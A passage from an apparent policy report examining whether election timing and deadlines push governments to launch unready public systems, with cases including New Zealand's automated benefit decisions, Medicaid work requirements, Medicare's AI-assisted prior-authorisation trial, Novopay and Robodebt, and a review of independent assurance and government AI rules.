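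Deadlines can also help people who are waiting. The FDA's average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Part of the improvement probably came from the fees, which paid for more reviewers. The Mercatus Center says that strict standards may deprive patients of helpful treatments, while lax ones may let unsafe drugs onto the market. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the time limits may do more good than harm overall, even if drugs approved near the limit are less safe.

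There is also a democratic argument that elections usefully push governments to finish work they would otherwise leave undone. A government wins office for a limited term, partly on its promises, and voters cannot judge a system that does not exist yet. If officials could postpone every launch until they felt ready, they could outlast any minister who wanted change. Marx found evidence that visible projects in Africa had fewer delays under more democratic governments, in a sample where 78% of projects finished late.

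These arguments apply to some systems more than others. Uninsured Americans in 2013 had good reason to want HealthCare.gov soon, but welfare recipients had no such reason to want Robodebt's debt letters. The democratic argument also assumes that voters can judge a system when they vote, which they cannot do if its errors emerge only after polling day.

The FDA's deadline also differs from most launch deadlines because the agency must reach a decision by the date but can refuse approval and send the application back to the company. A minister who announces an opening day has already promised to launch. Governments would keep much of the benefit of deadlines, including the pressure to stop postponing difficult choices, if they fixed the date for deciding whether a system was ready and left the decision itself open.

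### Data that could settle the question

To test whether deadlines cause failures, researchers would need a register of every large public system from the day its government approved it, including the successes and the projects that ministers cancelled. For each system, the register should include the officials' first estimate of the time required, made before ministers saw it, and every later change of date with the reason. It should also include the project's size, its managers' experience, the type of contract and the weeks of testing completed before launch. Researchers would also need to measure errors the same way for every system, for example by checking a random sample of decisions a year after launch. Counting scandals would be unreliable because journalists and opposition politicians look harder at some systems than at others.

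Researchers could use such a register to apply Carpenter's method. If elections cause haste, launches should cluster shortly before polling day, and those systems should have had less testing and make more errors than systems of similar size launched at other times. If weak staff or poor leadership is the real cause, error rates should be higher in projects with those weaknesses, however far away the election is. If both explanations are right, the extra errors before elections should be concentrated in badly managed projects.

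Fixed election dates, as in the United States, would make the comparison more reliable. A prime minister who can choose the date may call an election because a popular system has just opened, which would make it look as if the election had hurried the launch. Marx dealt with this problem by predicting election dates from constitutional rules instead of using the dates leaders chose.

The small number of projects is a harder obstacle. Suppose 30% of ordinary projects fail and an electoral deadline raises the figure to 45%, a serious effect. At the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers would need about 160 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Few governments launch that many large systems in a decade, so several countries would have to keep comparable records. Researchers could measure errors better by studying individual decisions within each system, but that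 would not solve this problem, because a million benefit decisions made by one system still come from a single launch.

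## AI in welfare and health services, 2025 and 2026

Several governments have recently handed more decisions about benefits and medical care to software, some of which uses AI. Four of these programmes have dates at very different distances from a national election:

| Programme | Date | Nearest national election |
|---|---|---|
| United States: AI-assisted approval of some Medicare treatments | Began 1 January 2026 | 3 November 2026, ten months later |
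| New Zealand: wider use of automated benefit decisions | Began 1 July 2026 | 7 November 2026, four months later |
| United States: work requirements for Medicaid | Due 1 January 2027 in most states | 3 November 2026, eight weeks earlier |
| United Kingdom: NHS rollout of AI tools | Announced July 2026 | Due by August 2029 |

A date near an election shows only that politicians had a chance to exploit the timing, so the three questions about the older cases apply here too.

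### New Zealand's automated benefit decisions

New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development makes millions of decisions a year about benefits and pensions. Until mid-2026, the law let it automate only some of them. The Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act gave the ministry a general power to approve an "automated electronic system" to make any decision or exercise any power under the provisions the law specifies.

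The Ministry of Social Development's official disclosure statement, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), describes three main uses of software. In regular reviews of people's circumstances, software continues a benefit at the same rate if the client confirms that the ministry's information is correct, and suspends it if the client doesn't reply in time. Software also processes medical certificates for some benefits when nothing has changed. When a child turns 18, it removes the child from the caregiver's benefit unless the caregiver has shown that the child is still dependent and in education. Staff must look at some cases first, such as those of people who have reported no changes for three years.

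1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reported the ministry's assurance that the changes would not involve generative AI such as ChatGPT. The planned decisions follow fixed rules, as Robodebt's did. But the general power refers only to an automated electronic system, a term that seems broad enough to cover a trained model later.

The law also strengthens some safeguards. It sets out what the ministry must consider in its standard for automated decisions and requires it to consult the Human Rights Commissioner about that standard. If the ministry cannot remove or sufficiently reduce unintended bias in a process, a person must be substantially involved in the decision. Clients should normally get at least 20 working days' notice before they have to supply information. Work and Income, the ministry's benefits service, says in its notice *Modernising our processes*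 (2026) that clients will learn when software has made a decision about them and that a person will carry out any review they request.

Most of these safeguards depend on the ministry supervising itself. The Privacy Commissioner's office supported them but remained concerned about the general power. A committee that advises on legislative design had also warned about how broad the power was, and the ministry said it had strengthened its oversight in response. The ministry had not consulted Māori specifically, although they make up a disproportionate share of people on benefits.

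The social development minister, Louise Upston, said automation would reduce delays, errors and unnecessary debt, and give staff more time with clients. The government also expected the package, together with a 2025 law on reviewing benefits, to save NZ$158 million over five years after operating costs. Within the 2026 law, only the change for 18-year-olds produces its own savings, about NZ$20.5 million.

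### A law passed in two days

The policy was more than a year old when it reached Parliament. Officials had prepared an analysis for a Cabinet committee in February 2025, and the government had announced the change in that year's budget, according to the National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), a statement by Upston. The government introduced the bill on 28 May 2026, the day of the next budget. Parliament passed it the following day under urgency, a procedure that let the government skip the select committee stage, when the public can comment. On the Breaking Views blog, Edlin (2026) wrote that the media were busy with the budget when the bill appeared.

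Opposition members said they could not examine the bill properly. Labour's Helen White complained that officials had blacked out the part of their analysis explaining what problem the bill was meant to solve. Ricardo Menéndez March of the Greens called the general power "a carte blanche expansion". He and other members cited Robodebt.

The Public Service Association, New Zealand's largest trade union, accused the government of using AI as a shortcut to cut jobs. In the union's *Government Cuts* (2026), its national secretary, Fleur Fitzsimons, said the government planned to dismiss 8,700 public servants without evidence that AI could replace workers on that scale. The union accepted that AI could make public servants more productive, but wanted the government to slow down. The union has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, but its concern about having enough staff to check automated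 decisions is reasonable regardless.

The government did not mention the election in any of its explanations for the bill. The start date, 1 July, is the first day of New Zealand's financial year. The government had also used urgency for the related law in 2025, when no election was due, so it does not hurry welfare bills only before elections.

The election may still explain why the government was in a hurry in May. A select committee normally has up to six months to examine a bill, and six months would have run past polling day on 7 November. But the government could have introduced the bill earlier, given a committee less time, or waited until after the election. The known effect of its choice was less public scrutiny. The ministry had carried out "high-level" analysis of the business processes and risks, and there is no evidence that the election shortened any software testing.

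### Payment errors before the election

In August 2026 it emerged that the ministry had wrongly stopped payments to thousands of people. The errors arose from the 2025 law, though critics soon linked them to automation. The law requires people on certain benefits to confirm their circumstances at least once a year. The ministry began these checks in March 2026 and expected to carry out about 330,000 a year.

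The Ministry of Social Development's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) identified two main causes. The law lacked a clause protecting the Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating costs, so the ministry suspended it for 16,270 pensioners and veterans. The ministry also underestimated the work. It expected a third of people to report a change in their circumstances, but about 80% of those who replied reported one, and fewer than expected used the online form. Some emails telling clients to check for new letters also failed to go out. As replies piled up, the ministry suspended payments to people who had answered on time.

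After checking 51,000 files individually, the ministry found that the backlog had led to wrongful suspensions for 2,460 people on a main benefit and 11,990 receiving other help, such as a supplement for housing costs. It owed the first group an average of NZ$390 each and the second NZ$140. Some suspensions ended before the next payment was due, so those people lost nothing. Together the two groups equal about one in ten of the 137,000 reviews it had carried out by September.

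In *Greens call on Upston to front up over welfare cuts*, Menéndez March blamed urgency and automated decisions. The evidence is stronger for urgency. A select committee might well have noticed the missing clause, although officials had overlooked it. The backlog arose because staff could not read the replies fast enough. Automation may have worsened its effects, since software that suspends payments on a fixed date will penalise people whose replies are still unread. However, the ministry did not state how many of the wrongful suspensions were automated.

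The union also blamed staff cuts. Fitzsimons argued in the Public Service Association's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) that if people could make so many mistakes with a rushed law, automation with less supervision could make them on a larger scale. According to the Labour Party's *Luxon and Upston need to apologise to Kiwis*, the ministry's staff warned about the winter payments on 30 April, but its leaders did not confirm the extent of the problem until 13 August.

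Ministers learned the facts late or were slow to admit them. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon had told Parliament he was confident that nobody had lost payments through processing delays. *Another apology from Luxon after beneficiaries miss out* (Crimp, 2026) reports that he apologised on 28 August but maintained that his statement had been correct when he made it. Upston had first answered no when asked whether anyone had lost payments this way, then changed her answer to "possibly".

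The payment errors became public about ten weeks before the vote. The final count, on 27 November, gave Luxon's three-party coalition 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority (News Wire, *Final New Zealand election count leaves the coalition one seat short*, 2026). Luxon would need support to remain in office from the centrist Opportunity Party, which won seven seats (Reuters, *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count*, 2026). The totals cannot establish whether the errors lost the coalition any votes.

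### How Congress chose the Medicaid date

The American tax and spending law of July 2025 requires many adults on Medicaid to show that they are working, studying or volunteering, unless they are exempt. The requirement applies in 43 states and Washington, DC, according to *Tracking Implementation of the 2025 Reconciliation Law*, a guide from the health-policy research organisation KFF. Most of the people affected have coverage because their state chose to extend Medicaid to more low-income adults. Nearly 20 million people were insured this way in 2025.

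House Republicans planned to start the work requirement in 2029. Axios (2025) reported that Speaker Mike Johnson said in May 2025 that states needed time to change their systems. But several Republicans who wanted deeper spending cuts voted with the Democrats to block the bill in committee. Two days later, four of them let it advance by voting "present". One of them, Chip Roy, suggested there had been progress towards an earlier start, according to NewsNation's *Scalise*. The majority leader, Steve Scalise, then announced that the requirement would begin in "early 2027" and said that lawmakers had discussed the practical problems with Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS.

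The House passed a version with a start date at the end of 2026. Axios' *House passes reconciliation bill with sweeping Medicaid changes* (2025) described that date as a demand of the Freedom Caucus, a group of hardline conservatives. The final law set the deadline at 1 January 2027 and allowed states to start sooner.

The documented motive for starting the work requirement earlier was to save money. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the requirement would save about $40 billion to $50 billion a year, according to Axios' *Conservatives push to accelerate work requirements* (2025). Starting two years earlier could therefore save up to $100 billion more, though the first years would probably save less than later ones.

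Critics suspected another motive. In December 2025, Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Guidance on Medicaid Work Requirements Leaves States Hanging* referred to an "attempt" to keep the loss of coverage out of public view until after the midterms. Axios had also noted that a 2027 start might spare Republican lawmakers from dealing with the effects before that vote. Both inferred a motive from the timing, and neither cited a statement by anyone who chose the date.

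The change of date doesn't fit that inference well. The original 2029 start was already after both the midterms and the 2028 presidential election. By moving it to 2027, Republicans made it likely that people would lose coverage before the presidential election. They may have avoided an even earlier date because of the midterms, but the states' need for time is enough to explain that. If the midterms did affect the choice, states probably got more time to prepare as a result.

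Despite the date, the policy was also partly visible before the election, because states had to begin notifying people by September 2026. Nebraska started the requirement on 1 May, six months before the vote.

### State readiness and the delay after the midterms

CMS issued its detailed rule on 1 June 2026, the deadline in the law. This left states seven months to build or change systems for checking eligibility, and Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reported doubts that they could do so in time. The administration issued the rule five months before an election, whereas in 2012 the health department held back rules that HealthCare.gov's builders needed.

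States had told researchers that they would have to make important decisions before the guidance arrived. KFF's *Challenges with Implementing Work Requirements* reports that some were already partway through multi-year computer projects and many had too few staff. Some use the same system for Medicaid and food assistance, and the law also changed the rules for food assistance. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Need More Time to Prepare for Medicaid Work Requirement* argued that states could not finish the changes early enough to test them properly. The center opposes such requirements, but states' accounts support its concern about time.

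Thirty of the affected states were also electing governors in November, according to KFF's *In 30 of the States Implementing Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026), and the incumbent was not running in 13 of them. A new governor might want to change the policy or replace the officials in charge just as the system was due to start.

States have different ways of checking who meets Medicaid's work requirement. Nebraska compiled an almost 300-page index of diagnosis and procedure codes to identify people who are exempt because they are medically frail. Software can match such codes by fixed rules. A handful of states were using AI for some of the work in spring 2026, according to KFF Health News' *States Rush To Figure Out How To Enforce Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements*, which reported a survey of 42 states and Washington, DC. In a June press release, CMS (2026) promoted automation and real-time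 checks, and announced $200 million in grants and more than $600 million in support promised by technology companies.

On 13 November, ten days after the midterms, CMS offered states six extra months before they had to deny or end anyone's coverage for not meeting the work requirement. The aim was to let states test and improve their systems, Landi reported in *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months* (2026). According to KFF's *CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026), states must still check whether people qualify during this period, which lasts until 30 June 2027. States can use these checks to compare their systems' results with people's actual circumstances before anyone loses coverage because of an error.

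The administration had good practical reasons for the delay, since states had warned that they would not be ready. Announcing the delay before the vote would have reminded voters of an unpopular cut and suggested that preparations were going badly. It would also have reassured people who feared losing coverage, so the election could have been a reason either to announce early or to wait. No evidence shows that CMS held back the announcement because of the election.

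States have until 11 December to decide whether to use the extra time. *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement* (Casolo, 2026) named Connecticut and California among the first. By 24 November, about a dozen states had said they would use it, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). Iowa had declined and planned to start on 1 December. An executive at Conduent, a contractor that helps several states run Medicaid, said many states were prepared but some relied on decades-old computer systems. The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse the requirement.

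The recent fall in food assistance is a warning of what could happen in Medicaid. The same law extended the food programme's work requirement to more people. The number receiving help fell by 14% nationally between June 2025 and August 2026, from 41.7 million to 35.9 million, and by about half in Arizona. Arizona officials attributed the state's decline to difficulty introducing the new requirements. Some people who left may no longer have qualified, so the fall does not measure the number of errors.

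### Medicare's AI-assisted approval trial

Medicare, the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. Private insurers often require this approval, called prior authorisation. On 1 January 2026 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, began testing prior authorisation in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial, known as WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers procedures that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain. It is due to run until the end of 2031.

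Six technology companies review the requests, using tools such as AI. CMS pays them a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim, which gives them a financial reason to refuse treatment. To limit this incentive, CMS requires a human clinician to review every refusal and withholds the company's payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. It also reduces payments to companies with low scores for accuracy and speed, but only by 5% to 10%, according to records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for them.

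CMS had announced the trial only six months before it began. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, warned that its software lacked some functions and was not fully tested. The company cited changing requirements and too little time for end-to-end testing with doctors and hospitals. Because CMS had decided not to postpone the start, Innovaccer proposed approving every request automatically until the software was ready.

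Its online portal was due to open on 5 January. CMS extended the deadline to 5 February, and the company missed that too. Other companies had different problems. In February CMS told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, when the limit was three. CMS also found that Zyter had sent no decision letters in Arizona. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the companies mostly attributed the trouble to a rushed start. Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter, which had joined about a month after the others, described its problems as technical.

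A survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State found that approvals took four to eight weeks for procedures that patients had previously received in about two. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who opposes the trial, published the results. Doctors in Ohio reported patients in severe pain while they waited. In the first three months, two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. High refusal rates might mean that the companies were wrongly denying care, or that doctors had been requesting treatments Medicare should not cover.

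Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota compared health records from the six trial states with those from elsewhere. Over the first six months, patients in the trial states received 15% fewer steroid injections than national trends would predict, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments. According to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), the researchers could not determine whether the treatments patients did not receive were wasteful or necessary. The drop was largest in the first three months, when backlogs were severe, so some treatments may only have been delayed.

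In *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, the physician Levin-Scherz notes that the records were not limited to Medicare patients. If the trial affected only Medicare patients, their use of the treatments must have fallen more than the study's overall figures indicate. Use of other treatments did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that the trial caused the fall.

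CMS chose the January date, and no published record connects it with the midterms. Making older people wait for treatment ten months before a vote offered little political credit. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that CMS officials defended the trial as a way to reduce fraud and control costs. A government can evidently refuse to postpone an unready system for reasons other than an election.

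Congress has not stopped the trial. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against considering a Democratic resolution to repeal it. In June a Republican-led House committee had approved a bill with a ban on funding the trial, but the bill stalled. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the document launching the trial to Congress before it took effect.

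### The NHS rollout in Britain

In July 2026 the NHS announced "a major rollout of new artificial intelligence tools" to speed up care and reduce waiting times (Aldane, 2026, *NHS to use AI for faster care delivery*). The tools are only part of a £10 billion programme.

Britain last held a general election in July 2024, and the next is not legally due until August 2029. Ministers can hope for credit before then, since patients notice shorter waits. But if the NHS rushes these tools into use in 2026 or 2027, the election date will explain the haste less well than it did for the national computer programme in 2002. Budgets or ministers' wish for early results would more likely be the cause.

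### Differences from the older cases

Officials acted sooner on the faults in the newer programmes than on Robodebt's. CMS was sending WISeR companies written warnings within weeks of the launch. By September, about six months after its checks began, New Zealand's ministry had repaid the people it identified. Australia kept using Robodebt's method for almost three years after the public learned of its errors. But outsiders helped to expose the newer faults too. The public saw the CMS letters only because of a lawsuit, and New Zealand's ministers at first denied that processing delays had stopped anyone's benefits.

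Innovaccer's plan also shows that an unready system need not harm the people waiting for a decision. If the company approves every request, Medicare may pay for some unnecessary treatment, but patients do not go without care because the software is unfinished. In New Zealand's reviews, people who fail to reply have their payments suspended. Medicaid's work requirement similarly puts people at risk if they cannot deal with the paperwork, but unlike Robodebt, it has a six-month delay that allows states to suspend that penalty while they correct their systems.

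The delay was politically easier than postponing HealthCare.gov would have been, because few people on Medicaid wanted to have to prove that they worked. Postponing the penalty reduces the government's savings but lets people keep a benefit they already have.

WISeR also gives its suppliers a different incentive from the NHS programme's payments for working systems, because the companies earn more when requests go unpaid. This incentive continues long after the launch, so a later start would have given them time to test their portals but would not have removed it.

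The AI itself is also harder to judge than the operation around it. CMS could count late letters within weeks, but finding wrongful refusals requires independent doctors to re-examine cases and researchers to follow patients who went without treatment. The published records contain little information about how accurate the companies' models are or how often clinicians overrule them. CMS has said it may add companies, regions and services in future years, and a June 2025 planning document listed cancer treatment and air ambulances as possible additions.

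## Independent assurance and the power to delay a launch

CMS kept the launch date for Medicare's AI-assisted approval trial even though its contractor for Ohio had warned that the software was not fully tested. An agency can easily discount such a warning, because a supplier that is behind schedule obviously benefits from more time. Independent assurance is examination by people who do not answer to those who want the launch. Their warnings should be harder to dismiss, but most of them can only give advice.

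### Forms of assurance and their powers

In a gateway review, a few experienced outsiders spend several days reading a project's documents and interviewing its staff. They rate the project's chances of success and report confidentially to the senior official responsible for it. Confidentiality encourages people to speak frankly, but the reviewers rarely test the software themselves.

A national audit office reports to the legislature. It can demand documents, often spends months on an investigation and publishes the results. But most of its reports come too late to affect a launch, and it has too few staff to follow every project.

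In independent technical verification, engineers from a separate firm compare the software with its requirements, inspect the code and repeat some of the tests. They are more likely than other reviewers to find the faults that would stop a system from working. The department that hires them usually decides who reads their reports. At HealthCare.gov, the outside technical reports went only to technical staff.

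Outside assessors of an AI system need cases with known answers that the developer did not use in training, and enough of them to measure the errors. An assessor needs roughly 1,800 honest claims to estimate a false positive rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. Measuring the rate as precisely for each of ten groups of claimants takes about 18,000. The assessor should also check how caseworkers use the results, since a wrong score does less harm if someone notices and corrects it.

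| Power | Who usually has it | Effect on a launch |
|---|---|---|
| To advise in private | Gateway reviewers, technical verifiers, most outside assessors of AI | Project leaders can ignore the advice without anyone else knowing |
| To publish | Audit offices, ombudsmen | Ministers can go ahead but may have to defend the decision |
| To block | Medicines regulators | The launch is illegal without approval |

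A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. The company has to supply the evidence that the drug is safe and effective, so missing evidence delays the sale. In a gateway review, the project's leaders can accept missing evidence as one more risk and go ahead with the launch.

Public computer systems would be harder to regulate this way because a government would be judging its own products, while the FDA judges those of other organisations. A benefits system would also need more than one approval, because the law and the software change. The power to refuse approval does not remove the pressure of a deadline, either. Carpenter and colleagues found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA approved just before its time limits, though FDA economists dispute the link.

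### Novopay

Novopay was a payroll system for about 110,000 staff in New Zealand's state schools. The Ministry of Education hired an Australian company, Talent2, to build and run it. It went live on 20 August 2012, and the first pay run underpaid 5,000 people and overpaid 700, according to *Novopay case study*, a chapter of the book *Adapting for Inertia* based on interviews with people involved. New Zealand held an election nine months before the launch, but no evidence connects the launch date with an election. The case is useful here because many outsiders examined the project and none stopped it.

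In January 2010 the consultancy Extrinsic told the ministry that it could not meet its original launch dates of May and September that year, while the project's board was still reporting a July launch. The ministry eventually accepted the advice about the dates and postponed the launch several times, by about two years in all. It was slower to deal with Extrinsic's other criticisms, which included confusion over responsibilities and testing. According to the Ministerial Inquiry into the Novopay Project (2013), the accounting firm PwC found much the same confusion in November 2010.

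By February 2012 the official running the project was calling 14 August the "absolutely last preferred date". The ministry set two "confidence points" at which the project had to meet explicit criteria, but it did not say what would happen if the project failed, so they were not stop rules. In April the project missed two of the four criteria at the first point, and work continued. At the second, on 31 May, formal testing by users was still incomplete. The ministry told ministers that the project had met the criteria, but wrote later in the same paper that it had met, or nearly met, seven of the eight.

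The paper also cited four independent advisers. Three were technology chiefs from other government bodies, who had each looked at one part of the project, read some documents and held an interview of one or two hours. The fourth was a PwC partner from Australia who knew about a troubled health payroll in Queensland. Between them, they had warned that the ministry was very unlikely to be ready to run the service, and had suggested launching in phases and pressing for an option to postpone. The ministry told ministers that the advisers, on balance, recommended continuing. Computerworld's *ICT Council members get ministry apology over Novopay advice* reports that the ministry later apologised to the three technology chiefs.

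Other people assumed that somebody else was checking the whole project. The firm that had reviewed it regularly did its last review in July 2010. The State Services Commission, which monitored large government projects, believed PwC had taken over, as did the Auditor-General's office and two former heads of the ministry. PwC said this had never been part of its job, and the Ministerial Inquiry into the Novopay Project found its engagement documents clear. The Auditor-General's office considered holding an inquiry into the delays but was reassured because the Commission was monitoring them. But the Commission's monitor had joined the project's board in August 2011. Steven Joyce, the minister who took charge of Novopay after the launch, told RNZ that the Commission had effectively lost its independent view.

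PwC's position became more awkward in June 2012, when it stopped providing assurance and began helping to run the project. At the ministry's insistence, PwC agreed to defer NZ$68,000 of its fees until the new system had taken over. A PwC partner then attended the August meeting that confirmed the launch. The inquiry accepted that the deferred fees had made no difference, because the ministry had in effect decided in May to launch, but it criticised the arrangement.

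By August the ministry also had little choice. It had developed a fallback plan with Datacom, the company running the old payroll, but let the option lapse by the end of June. The inquiry concluded that keeping to the August date had "severely compromised the completeness of the testing programme". Six days before the project's board confirmed the launch, the ministry's chief internal auditor had reported that they could not give assurance that all the necessary controls were in place.

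The evidence conflicts on what part ministers played in this. The inquiry found that officials had given them poor and sometimes misleading advice. But a senior ministry executive quoted in *Novopay case study* said pressure from ministers was "central" to the final decision, and that people were too frightened for their careers to object. Both accounts could be true, since frightened officials have a reason to write optimistic papers. The executive spoke anonymously, though, and ministry staff had an interest in sharing the blame with ministers.

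Nobody held a gateway review before the launch. Several people interviewed for the book thought an independent body should decide whether a system is ready, so that the decision isn't left to people under pressure to launch. The project that later replaced parts of Novopay used gateway reviews, and another chapter, *Change the nature of what is to be governed*, reports that they helped. But that project also had an experienced leader and introduced its system in small pieces, so the reviews may explain only part of its success.

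### When reviewers are wrong or ministers hear the wrong answer

A gateway review can also give a bad plan more authority. *Governance doesn't seem to be working too well*, a book by a former official in New South Wales, describes a large state computer project that had already restarted several times when its team wrote a new business case. The gateway reviewers praised the plan, and the government approved the full budget. Staff began to question the plan as soon as work started, and they eventually took an unrelated approach. The project finished far over time and budget.

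The author does not name the project, so nobody can check the account against the review. Still, the account raises a reasonable doubt about whether the reviewers knew enough to challenge the plan. In a short review, reviewers can establish that a business case has all the required parts without establishing that the estimates are realistic. But the method can work, since the 2002 reviewers of the NHS programme recognised an unrealistic timetable.

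Novopay's misleading briefing had a close parallel twelve years later. In March 2024 New Zealand's business ministry asked the immigration minister, Erica Stanford, to approve more money for an identity-checking system, and told her that the latest independent review had found the project sound and achievable. The review had actually raised doubts about whether the project would deliver at all and whether it should continue. Stanford asked to see the review and refused the money. The ministry abandoned the project in November 2025 after seven years and NZ$33 million, according to 1News' *Seven years, $33m, no results* (2026). An outside consultant found no evidence that officials had meant to mislead the minister, but the Public Service Commissioner ordered a further investigation.

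In both New Zealand cases, the reviewers gave a useful warning, but officials changed its meaning when they summarised it. This would have been harder if the reviewers had sent their reports directly to the ministers.

### The undelivered report and the misled Ombudsman

Robodebt was already running when outsiders examined it, so they could have limited the harm but not prevented the launch. In February 2017 the Department of Human Services hired PwC, for A$853,859 before tax, to find and fix problems with the online system. The contract did not include checking whether income averaging produced correct debts.

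PwC presented its findings to the minister, Alan Tudge, on 22 May. It also completed a report, 106 pages long in one version, which concluded that the department needed to redesign how it ran the scheme and revise its expected savings. The department paid PwC in full but never received the report. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that either the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, or her deputy, Malisa Golightly, had probably decided not to accept it for fear that it would become public, most likely through a leak. The slides shown to Tudge carried less risk of this because they were confidential Cabinet material.

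The Royal Commission thought the report was more critical than the slides, but the later investigators found it no more damning. If the investigators were right, the minister learned the main findings and only the public did not. The department also influenced the slides. Golightly requested extensive changes and asked PwC to add a statement that the online approach was sound, if PwC agreed. A PwC partner privately asked how far the firm was presenting Golightly's message instead of its own analysis.

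The Commonwealth Ombudsman had the power to publish but relied on officials for much of the evidence. According to Royal Commission findings quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Serena Wilson of the Department of Social Services did not mention the 2014 legal warning when she met the Ombudsman's staff in January 2017. The Ombudsman later received the warning with a false explanation that the scheme had changed since the lawyers wrote it. Officials withheld the instructions given to the lawyers, which would have shown that the explanation was untrue. Also in January 2017, Golightly considered getting an outside legal opinion on the whole scheme but worried that it might "scare the horses", and no one obtained one.

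In the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), the Australian government promised to strengthen the Ombudsman's powers and to give officials a legal duty to assist its investigations. The department told the anti-corruption investigators in February 2026 that the government had carried out the Royal Commission's recommendations on the Ombudsman. A legal duty makes concealment riskier for officials, but investigators still have to know which documents to ask for.

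### Making it visible when ministers override a warning

Britain has a formal procedure for disagreements between ministers and their most senior officials. A department's accounting officer must judge whether a proposal is within the department's legal powers, proper, good value and feasible. If the proposal fails any of these tests, the officer needs a written direction from the minister before going ahead. The government normally publishes the direction, and the minister takes responsibility for the decision.

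In May 2018, for example, Jonathan Slater, the top civil servant at the Department for Education, advised delaying a new technical qualification, the T Level, from 2020 to 2021. The education secretary, Damian Hinds, kept the 2020 date by issuing a direction, which made it public that he had overruled Slater's advice.

A direction can therefore cover a launch date. But an accounting officer usually assesses a computer project when the department commits the money, often years before launch, and a less senior official later decides whether the system is ready. Accounting officers are also reluctant to disagree publicly with a minister. The procedure would probably not have stopped Robodebt, because senior officials were defending the scheme themselves.

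Published risk ratings can draw attention to a troubled project without such a confrontation. Britain publishes a red, amber or green rating for each of its largest projects once a year. The ratings are months old when they appear, so a system can go live before the public sees the relevant rating. Governments can also limit what they publish. The Queensland Audit Office (2020) described a public website where government departments reported 118 technology projects, 47% of them on time. The departments chose which projects to include, within published criteria, and the website left out other public bodies with projects worth at least A$0.5 billion.

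In Britain and Australia, ministers are expected to postpone new policies and large contracts during an election campaign if these can reasonably wait. The conventions are meant to protect the next government's choices and do not require anyone to check that a system is safe. They also generally allow officials to carry on with policies already approved, which can include switching on a new system. Robodebt's first online release went ahead on this basis in the month of the 2016 election.

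Extending the British procedure to go-live would be more useful than banning launches in the last few months before an election. Officials might respond to a ban by hurrying to launch before it began, as Colombian officials hurried to sign contracts. Under the extended procedure, the accounting officer would publish the assurers' conclusions before the launch and would need a direction if the system had not met the assurers' conditions. This would apply at any time, so nobody would have to prove that an election had influenced the launch date.

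### Rules for government AI in December 2026

The main American rules are in the Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025), known as M-25-21. They apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people. According to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, AI that affects how public health insurance allocates care is presumed to be high-impact. Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it, assess its likely effects and have the assessment reviewed by someone who did not help develop the system. If the agency cannot reduce the risks enough, it must stop using the system.

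The reviewer can work for the same agency. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, explains that the agency's chief AI officer can also waive any of the required safeguards if they would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment" to the agency's work. An agency with a fixed launch date might argue that unfinished tests are such an impediment. The officer's approval is a weak check because the same officer must also promote AI within the agency. The previous administration's rules also allowed waivers, but on narrower grounds.

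Small pilots are exempt from the full requirements if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer approves them. Medicare's trial would be hard to describe as small or limited, since it covers six states for six years. But agencies had 365 days from April 2025 to document their compliance, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, and the trial began about three months before that deadline. M-25-21 does not bind the states building systems for Medicaid's work requirement.

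Agencies are supposed to disclose their waivers publicly and report them to the White House budget office. Langevin could not tell from the published plans of the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration whether either had granted any. The Department of Labor and a small agency that supervises offenders said they did not expect to need waivers. Langevin also cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required by earlier federal AI rules, so poor compliance predates M-25-21.

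The European Union's AI Act treats AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits as high-risk. Providers must manage the system's risks, document how it works, test its accuracy and make human oversight possible. Public bodies must also assess its effects on people's rights before first using it. But for most welfare systems, the provider checks its own compliance and needs no outside approval. The Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would probably not have applied to Robodebt's averaging.

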